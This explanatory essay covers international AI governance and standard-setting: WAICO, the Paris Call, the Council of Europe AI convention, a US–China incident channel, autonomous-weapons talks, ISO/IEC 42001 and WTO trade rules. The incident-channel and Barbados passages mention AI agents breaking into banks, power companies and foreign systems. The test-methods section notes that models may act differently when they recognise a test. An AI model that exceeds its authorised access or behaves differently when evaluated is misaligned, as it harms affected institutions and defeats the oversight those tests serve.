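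The global AI safety framework that Guterres urged need not be a framework convention, despite its name. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he spoke of strengthening national approaches without assuming a single model for all. Countries would use common terms and produce assessments that others could compare with their own. Governments could do this through a declaration, but independent oversight with a right of access to models would almost certainly need national laws or a treaty.

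The summit had little legal force. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described its closing text as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, starting with about $3 billion, but the text named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will inherit a nonbinding deadline.

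Bridgetown was more useful as a place for small states to say what they wanted. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted the right to switch off a system to be a condition of buying it. Barbados could demand that as a contract term without waiting for a treaty, but a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power unless others insist on the same term.

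Many states could do little with a warning even if they got one. High-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to a UN envoy's figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*. The Scientific Panel has also raised the problem that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Safety tests in English could therefore miss the failures that matter most to users in Bridgetown or Lagos.

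### China's organisation in Shanghai

China is further along with a treaty than the UN. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

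Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. On 6 November China became the first of them to ratify, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). This suggests China is the depositary, the state that keeps a treaty's official papers and records who has joined.

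No full text of the agreement appears to be public. The summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Outsiders cannot tell from this summary what organs WAICO will have, how members will vote, who will appoint its head, whether it has a dispute procedure, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. They therefore cannot judge whether one member will control WAICO's decisions.

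*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The list does not include inspections, audits or incident reports. For now, WAICO looks more like a development and standards organisation than a safety agency.

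According to EIN Presswire's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave Guterres three reasons for creating it: AI should benefit people everywhere, poorer countries need help to keep up, and the UN should have the primary role in governing AI. China also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather warning system for 30 countries, according to EIN Presswire's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). A government that cannot get chips or engineers may find this more useful than a statement about existential risk. Guterres attended the signing and welcomed the initiative.

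The case against WAICO starts with China's role in it. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, seems to hold its treaty papers and is by far its strongest AI developer. If WAICO harmonises standards around Chinese products, members may find it expensive to buy from anyone else later. Promises of technical help could also make small members reluctant to vote against China. WAICO also cannot act as an intermediary between the two leading powers while one of them is not a member.

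An institution can become independent of the country that proposed it. The IAEA began as an American idea, and its first Director General was a former American congressman. But the Soviet Union joined the negotiations over its statute and sat on its Board from the start, so a rival of the United States could object from inside the agency. WAICO has no comparable member, and publishing the agreement would be an easy first step towards addressing the suspicion that it serves China, which proposed it.

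### The Paris Call and the Council of Europe's treaty

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The heads of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, also signed. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go badly wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

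Having companies and states sign the same promise lets companies start to act without waiting for a law, but it also makes the promise hard to classify. A company that breaks it violates no treaty, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. The same announcement described a public directory of non-sensitive test results. If the directory appears, outsiders could at least see which signatories had submitted to tests.

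The list has grown a little. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. The number of national leaders had tripled in two weeks, while the number of AI leaders had risen by perhaps one. Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles to gain access to markets. That would turn a voluntary promise into a requirement for doing business, but only through laws that the signatory states have not yet passed. Britain plans to take AI safety to the G20, the group of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027.

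The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected, make developers or users assess risks as a system changes, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party reports on its measures to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

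The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Two states can therefore treat the same company differently and both comply.

The convention has several exemptions that matter for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that a laboratory uses only internally might be exempt until it did harm, which is too late for the risks that worry the laboratories themselves. The drafters were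 writing a human rights treaty, so it would be unfair to judge it as an arms control agreement.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Four more parties must ratify, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe members, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. The database does not list any EU member state separately.

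The United States, under President Biden, and the United Kingdom signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. The current American government opposes international AI regulation, so the United States is unlikely to ratify it soon. China has not signed. The treaty is the most developed one on AI, but it may well enter into force without binding the home governments of most frontier developers.

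### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House now calls "super intelligence") and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

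Neither government needs to ratify anything to set up the channel, and either can stop answering. The channel can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 with a short memorandum, and it lasted through several crises because both wanted it to work. But that hotline connected leaders who already controlled the weapons they were discussing, whereas a company usually learns of an AI incident before governments do.

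A laboratory that notices its agent has entered a foreign system would have to tell its own government, which would decide whether the incident is serious enough to warrant a warning and then contact the other side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to reveal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold and technical staff to run the channel.

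The Medicare breach shows why the domestic part matters, since a hotline between two capitals would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The government might learn of an incident that size from the news before it heard from the laboratory.

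The channel also has no neutral body to examine evidence. If Beijing reports that a rogue AI agent attacked an American power company by accident, Washington must decide whether to believe it without an independent review of the logs. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he has also said that dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence. The channel is modest, but unlike the Paris Call or WAICO, it includes both governments whose developers lead the field.

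### The American case against "globalist regulation"

Trump gave his reasons to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He described AI as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, and said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He has repeatedly warned that broad international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China.

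His administration's second argument is about who should decide. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He wanted governance to rest on national independence and cooperation between governments. On this view, a UN agency would give power over American companies to officials American voters cannot remove, and to governments that build no frontier models and would lose little if their development slowed.

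The administration's alternative relies on national authority, voluntary commitments by companies and direct deals with other governments. In September 2026 Trump brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He also reached his agreement with Xi that month. The administration therefore rejects arrangements in which other states could outvote the United States or send inspectors to its laboratories, but it does not oppose every international arrangement.

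Guterres gave the most direct reply at the Shanghai conference in July, when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The argument from national independence also applies to Australia and Barbados, since an American AI agent can violate their independence without any vote there. If sovereignty is the principle, an affected state has some claim to a say in the precautions.

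The argument about the race with China is harder to answer. A common rule might even preserve the American lead if both sides kept it, but the lead could disappear if China secretly broke the rule. The race is therefore a weak reason to refuse a rule only if inspectors could reliably detect cheating.

Better inspection would not answer the objection about accountability. Americans who think no foreign official should decide when an American company may release a model will still think so if the official is honest and the inspections work. An international body could partly answer the objection by only confirming facts and leaving decisions to national regulators. Guterres's call for compatible national approaches allows for this arrangement, but his demand for independent oversight would still meet resistance in Washington.

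Self-regulation also faces the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. A voluntary code might ease the problem among American firms if they trusted each other, but it gives them no assurance about Chinese laboratories. The American and Chinese governments would have to provide that assurance, through the channel or something stronger.

### How consensus held up a treaty on autonomous weapons

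The talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running test of whether governments can write binding rules on AI. These weapons, which the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems, select and attack targets without a human approving the strike. Not all of them use AI. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties.

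This convention already has the structure that many people want for AI. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the main treaty sets general terms, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties therefore only need to add a protocol to regulate a new weapon. But they decide by consensus, and they have not restricted a new type of weapon since the 1990s. Their last protocol, in 2003, dealt with clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting.

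Consensus is hard to reach even among well-meaning parties. If each of the 128 had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28% (0.99^128). Real objections are less random, and a single determined opponent can block consensus.

At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. An expert group had already agreed on elements of a text, after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it in September sessions. They removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike. This comes from RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relies largely on The Guardian for its account of the conference. Diplomats said Russia had deliberately delayed the discussions. Its procedural objections led to several formal meetings being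 cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Other governments besides Russia had doubts. The United States looked for a compromise but would not commit to a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran said they supported a protocol or were at least open to one. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year. Under a consensus rule, governments with milder doubts can let the most stubborn one take the blame, so it is hard to know how many of them would have voted no.

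Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the agreed mandate tells an expert group to "develop" an instrument. The group has two years and must work by consensus. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, the central disagreement that the conference postponed.

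The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It also cited a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both assessments are fair, because the parties have at least agreed to write something after more than ten years of discussion, but the weapons are already in use and may look quite different by 2028.

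The supporters could leave and negotiate their own treaty, as governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions did after similar frustrations, concluding one in 2008. They could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty text by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly within days, and it passed by 154 votes to 3.

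A General Assembly vote cannot make a state join a treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the states most likely to use them, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful precedent, because China abstained in the 2013 vote but joined in 2020. The United States, however, voted for that treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

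## How technical standards for AI are written

Governments that cannot agree on an AI treaty still send experts to the same standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is subcommittee 42 of the first joint technical committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and it has worked on AI since 2018, when it first met in Beijing under an American chair. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* lists the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia among its voting members. By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*.

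The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one per country. China's is a government agency, while the American National Standards Institute is a private non-profit. A body that wants a say in AI standards can join SC 42 as a participating member, and ISO then requires it to vote on the committee's drafts. Observing members mainly follow the work.

### ISO/IEC 42001, from proposal to publication

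SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019. It approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and a project plan that October, according to its meeting history (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

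Under the current rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body, the committee's secretariat or certain partner organisations can propose a standard. The participating members vote by correspondence, usually over twelve weeks. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them must nominate experts to do the work. A vote against the proposal counts only if the national body gives a reason. SC 42 followed an older version of these rules for 42001.

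The experts, who take part in a personal capacity, then write a working draft and must reach consensus on it before passing it to the whole committee. For 42001 this took less than a year, since the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* already included it among the committee drafts in September 2021.

National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. New drafts follow until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a matter of substance. Objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto a draft. In October 2024, for example, Germany and the United Kingdom objected when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to ballot a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. A later ISO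 project list shows the template at the committee stage.

An enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those outside SC 42, for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. Suppose all 49 participating members vote, 33 for and 16 against. That meets the two-thirds requirement, but 16 is nearly a third of 49, so the draft fails unless at least 15 bodies from outside the committee vote for it. The enquiry on 42001 was open at the end of 2022, when the AI Standards Hub posted a notice reminding British readers to comment.

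If the enquiry leads to technical changes, national bodies vote again on a final draft. The same thresholds apply, and nobody can change the substance at this stage. National bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December.

Work on ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from the approval of the project plan and more than four years from the first advisory group. ISO and IEC now cancel projects that have not reached the final vote after 36 months, although a committee can ask for up to a year more. Under that rule, 42001 would have reached the final vote with only a few weeks to spare.

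### What 42001 requires

India adopted the standard without changes as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). It requires top management to write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI systems against them, and consider the consequences for individuals and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. It must also audit itself, review the results and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and keeping logs while a system is in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

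ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score for models, forbids no capability and contains no test that an outsider could run. Suppose two developers find that their models sometimes help a novice break into a computer network, and one accepts a success rate of 1 in 1,000 attempts while the other accepts 1 in 10. Both can conform to the standard if they set their limits through a documented process, act on them and keep the records.

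To follow the control on incidents, a company must plan how to inform the users of an AI system. The agency in the Medicare case was not a user, so a company could follow the control without warning it. Another control covers other affected parties, but the company only has to work out what it is obliged to report to them. Anthropic obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. Thirteen months later, it dropped its promise to pause development, a promise the standard does not require.

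A standard about procedures can be used by both a frontier developer and a bank with a chatbot, and a rule about who investigates failures goes out of date more slowly than a test does. An auditor can also check whether anyone in the company is responsible for incidents. But customers are mistaken if they take certification as evidence that a model is safe.

### Test methods and the government institutes

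A standard with a pass mark needs a test that gives roughly the same result in every competent laboratory, and few such tests exist for frontier AI. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one that allows 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), even though both have measured correctly. A rule against models "capable" of the task therefore needs to specify the number of attempts, the prompts, the tools and the time allowed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

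Several governments have set up institutes to develop methods for testing AI models and to run tests themselves, often under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name from "Network of AI Safety Institutes" to "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", which describes its work better.

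The members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results. In the first exercise, in late 2024, they tested one of Meta's openly available Llama models and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. The next exercise compared how models behaved in ten languages. In 2025 the members moved on to agents, looking at fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises were small, but they dealt with inconsistent results, a problem that a standards committee would otherwise meet halfway through drafting.

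If SC 42 set pass marks before anyone had settled the test methods, it could tie companies to a poor test for years, and developers would learn to do well on it. SC 42 has started on some of the groundwork. ISO's project list, from 2025 or later, includes early-stage documents on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on the data that an incident report should contain.

China was not a founding member of the network, but it votes in SC 42. Chinese developers would probably have no reason to treat the institutes' agreed methods as more than an American and allied product until a committee like SC 42 approved them.

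### ITU, IEEE and the European committee

SC 42 has competitors, and they differ mainly in who can take part.

| Body | Who takes part | How it approves a text | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Two thirds of participating members in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | Management systems, terminology, data quality, testing |
| ITU study groups | States, with companies and universities as paying members | A short final comment period for purely technical texts; states decide on texts that touch on policy | Machine learning in telecom networks, multimedia |
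| IEEE | Individuals or firms, depending on the project | At least 75% of the ballot group responds, and at least 75% of those voting approve | Ethics in system design, transparency, bias |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies in Europe | Weighted national votes | Standards to support the EU AI Act |

The ITU is a UN agency, so governments have more control there than in ISO. But companies can write proposals and argue for them in the ITU's expert committees, called study groups. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese firms, including the telecom company ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were shaping the ITU's proposed standards for facial recognition. Such standards matter most in developing countries that lack the staff to write their own.

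IEEE, a professional association of engineers based in the United States, is the most open to individual participants. Engineers can join many of its working groups without a nomination from a national body. This brings in people whom a government or employer might not have sent, but the work can still be slow. IEEE's standard on addressing ethical concerns during system design took about five years and appeared in 2021.

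The European committee, JTC 21, has the hardest job. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of European standards bodies, set it up in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas covered by the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadline was April 2025, and JTC 21 missed it. The committee could not just copy ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard lets an organisation judge risks against its own objectives, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Few people know how to turn a fundamental right into something an auditor can check, and most of them can't work on standards full-time.

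In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that late standards could be published after a successful enquiry without a final vote, and that small groups would finish the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The quality management standard was the first of these to reach public enquiry, also in October 2025. The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and the missing standards were a large part of the case for the amendment that postponed those rules that July.

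Adopting a finished text was much quicker. JTC 21 submitted ISO/IEC 42001 itself to a European enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026. Europe can therefore move quickly when SC 42 has already debated the content, but the adopted text does not replace the quality management standard that the Act needs.

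### Who takes part

SC 42's membership has become less concentrated in rich countries. ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 participating and 26 observing members, and more than a third of these national bodies came from developing countries. Over 800 experts were involved.

Membership is a poor guide to who drafts the standards. In 2022, 15 of the 35 participating members came from EU countries, three from Africa (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Uganda) and none from Latin America, although Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were observers. The United States and China had one vote each, while the 15 EU bodies could have blocked any draft if they had voted together.

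The same plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists 32 editor posts across 29 current projects, some of which had two editors. China and Japan held five posts each, South Korea and the United Kingdom four each, and Germany and India three each. The United States held one, on a project it co-edited with China. No editor came from Africa or Latin America. By 2024 a South African was jointly leading a group on language processing, so this may be changing slowly.

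Meetings are free to attend, and roughly half of the 250 or so people at a full SC 42 meeting join online. The larger cost is the experts' time, which someone must pay for over several years. A large technology company can afford that more easily than a consumer group or the standards office of a small country. Civil society can take part formally through SC 42's partner organisations, which can comment, propose projects and nominate experts but cannot vote. These partners have included Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and a body for small businesses.

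SC 42's lists of officers and editors give countries but not employers, which makes the influence of companies hard to measure. A multinational can also have staff on the delegations of several countries. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at JTC 21 in January 2025 and reported that 55% of the 143 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. The group isn't neutral, and attendance isn't the same as influence, but an imbalance that large probably has some effect on the drafts.

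### Why some countries win

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, is the best-known study of power in these committees. It starts from the cost of switching to a new standard. If an international standard matches what a firm already does, the firm pays almost nothing to comply, while its foreign rivals may have to redesign their products. Firms therefore have good reason to fight over technical details, even when all of them would benefit from a common standard.

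According to one account, the winners in international standard-setting are those who get involved early and speak with one voice. Once experts have built a draft around one approach, a late objector has to persuade them to discard months of work. Early involvement depends on how a country organises standard-setting at home. In much of Europe, a single national body tells firms about international projects and presents their agreed position. In the United States, hundreds of standards organisations compete, so firms often hear about a project later and may arrive without an agreed position.

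Büthe and Mattli tested this with surveys of firms and found that American companies did worse than European ones in ISO and IEC. The advantage was reversed in international accounting standards, where the United States had one central standard-setter and several continental European countries had more fragmented systems. The comparison is persuasive because the American economy was just as large in both cases, so market size alone cannot explain the difference.

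SC 42 gives their theory some support. China, which has a centralised system, had five editors in 2022, while the United States had one, despite its lead in the technology. But Americans chaired the committee and ran its secretariat. Editors must also follow the instructions of their working group, so the number of editors is a rough measure of a country's influence.

Defenders of expert consensus see these committees differently. *Engineering Rules* (2019), JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's history of standard-setting since the 1880s, describes engineers who saw the work as a public service and tried to settle questions on technical merit. Several of ISO's rules encourage this. Chairs, secretariats and editors must set aside their national positions, committees have to answer every comment, and members can appeal. Standards are also voluntary, so if a few firms write one that suits nobody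 else, the others can ignore it.

This defence works well for many of SC 42's subjects. Rival countries all benefit from a shared vocabulary or a common format for system logs, and an engineer's employer may have no strong preference about the details. The defence works less well for deciding how much risk the public should bear, because engineers have no special authority on that question. A standard is also harder to ignore once a law, a trade rule or a large customer requires it. In these cases Büthe and Mattli's warning matters more, and a government that takes no interest until the enquiry vote is probably too late.

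### Three model generations to write one standard

When SC 42 approved the project plan for 42001, OpenAI's GPT-3 was a few months old. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, around the time of the enquiry, and GPT-4 followed before the final vote. If frontier models go out of date within a year, a 38-month project spans about three generations of them.

Much of the delay is procedural. The normal voting and comment periods for a proposal, a committee draft, an enquiry draft and a final draft add up to 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6). Even if experts wrote each text overnight, a standard that went through every stage would take almost nine months.

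The plans of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 show how slowly it takes up new subjects. In its 2025 plan, one working group expected to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months. Another put a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) more than five years away. SC 42 published its basic AI terminology in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. ISO's later project list shows an amendment on generative AI, which produces text and images, still at the enquiry stage.

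ISO and IEC already have a faster alternative to a full standard, the Publicly Available Specification, which needs only an eight-week ballot and a simple majority. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted, 25 could approve one, while a full standard would need at least 33. A committee can also adopt a document from an outside organisation this way, which would suit a test method that the government institutes had tried out. After six years at most, the committee must convert the specification into another kind of document or withdraw it. The drawback is that a smaller group can approve a specification, and because the rules allow competing specifications on the same subject, two rival blocs could each publish their own test.

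Codes of practice are written outside the standards bodies. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from around a thousand participants. They missed the legal deadline by two months but took about a quarter as long as the drafters of ISO/IEC 42001. The code calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, so it addresses concerns about frontier AI much more directly than a general management-system standard does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU could work this quickly partly because it did not need the agreement of the United States or China, so the code is a poor model for a neutral international process. SC 42 could still use its text as a starting point.

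A "living standard" would leave the stable parts of a document unchanged and update the rest more often. For instance, the main text could require a developer to test for dangerous cyber capabilities, while a separate list named the tests in current use. ISO/IEC rules allow for this, since a committee can publish a standard as a database or ask for a maintenance agency to handle frequent changes. Ordinary standards can wait up to five years for their first review, which is too long for a list of AI tests.

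The living standard looks the most promising of these remedies for frontier AI, but it would move much of the power from the committee to whoever maintains the list. Getting one hard test dropped from the list could help a developer more than winning a vote on the main text, and far fewer people would notice. The maintenance agency would therefore need members from rival countries, some independence from the companies whose models it affects, and a duty to publish its reasons for every change. These requirements would slow updates somewhat, but an update every few months would still be much faster than a new standard every three years.

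## How voluntary standards come to bind across borders

A company that ignores ISO/IEC 42001 breaks no law, but foreign governments and markets can make it expensive for a country to ignore a standard. Trade law, aviation and banking each have a working method for doing this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the three methods for AI.

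### What trade law does with a standard

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, in force since 1995, is meant to stop governments from using product rules to shut out foreign goods. It distinguishes voluntary standards from technical regulations, which sellers must obey. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly finished "as a basis for" the regulation. It can depart from the standard only where following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for example because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem.

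Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation follows one and serves an objective that the agreement names, such as safety or national security, a WTO tribunal presumes that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another government can still try to prove that it is.

If SC 42 published a test of whether household robots obey a command to stop, a country that required robots to pass it would be fairly safe from WTO complaints. If the country instead wrote its own incompatible test, it might have to defend that test against any WTO member whose companies make robots.

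In *EC – Sardines*, a dispute at the WTO, a standard that nobody could enforce directly led to a change in the law of 15 countries. A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, found mainly around Europe's coasts. Peru tinned a related Pacific species. Under a standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, sellers could call that fish sardines too if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". The EU argued that the name would mislead European shoppers, but Peru showed that the qualifier would inform them. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, ruled for Peru. WTO rules required the regulation to be based on the Codex standard, and a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. The EU changed its rule the following year.

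The Appellate Body put the burden of proof on the complaining country, which must show that the international standard would have achieved the regulation's aim. It also held that a standard can count as international even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus.

### Which AI bodies would qualify

In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles that a body should follow when writing an "international" standard: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The body should publish its drafts, let all WTO members take part on equal terms, favour no supplier or region, respond to real needs, avoid duplicating other bodies' work, and help poorer countries participate.

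Part of the 2012 ruling in *US – Tuna II* depended on whether a standard-setting body was open to new members. The United States let sellers label tuna "dolphin-safe" only on conditions that most of the Mexican fleet could not meet. Mexico's boats followed a regional agreement with its own definition of dolphin-safe, and Mexico argued that the United States should have used that definition. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a new country could join the agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite it, and Mexico had not proved that the invitation was a formality. The body behind the definition was therefore not an international standardising body, and the United States had no duty to use its definition.

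The same ruling treated the American dolphin-safe label as a technical regulation, even though sellers did not have to use it, because they could not call their tuna dolphin-safe without meeting the label's requirements. If a government reserved the term "safe AI" for products that passed its own tests, that rule might also count as a technical regulation.

Applied to the bodies now writing AI standards, the openness test gives roughly these results.

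| Body | Who can join | Would its standards count under Article 2.4? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | One national standards body per country | Very probably |
| ITU | States, with companies as non-voting members | Very probably |
| IEEE | Engineers and firms from anywhere | Disputed: American policy looks at how a body works, while EU law recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards bodies | No, unless a global body adopts them |
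| Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members | Probably not |
| WAICO | All states, under its founding agreement | Possibly |

A club can write an excellent test, and its members can require it in their own markets, but they cannot use Article 2.4 to make outsiders follow it unless a body such as SC 42 adopts the test.

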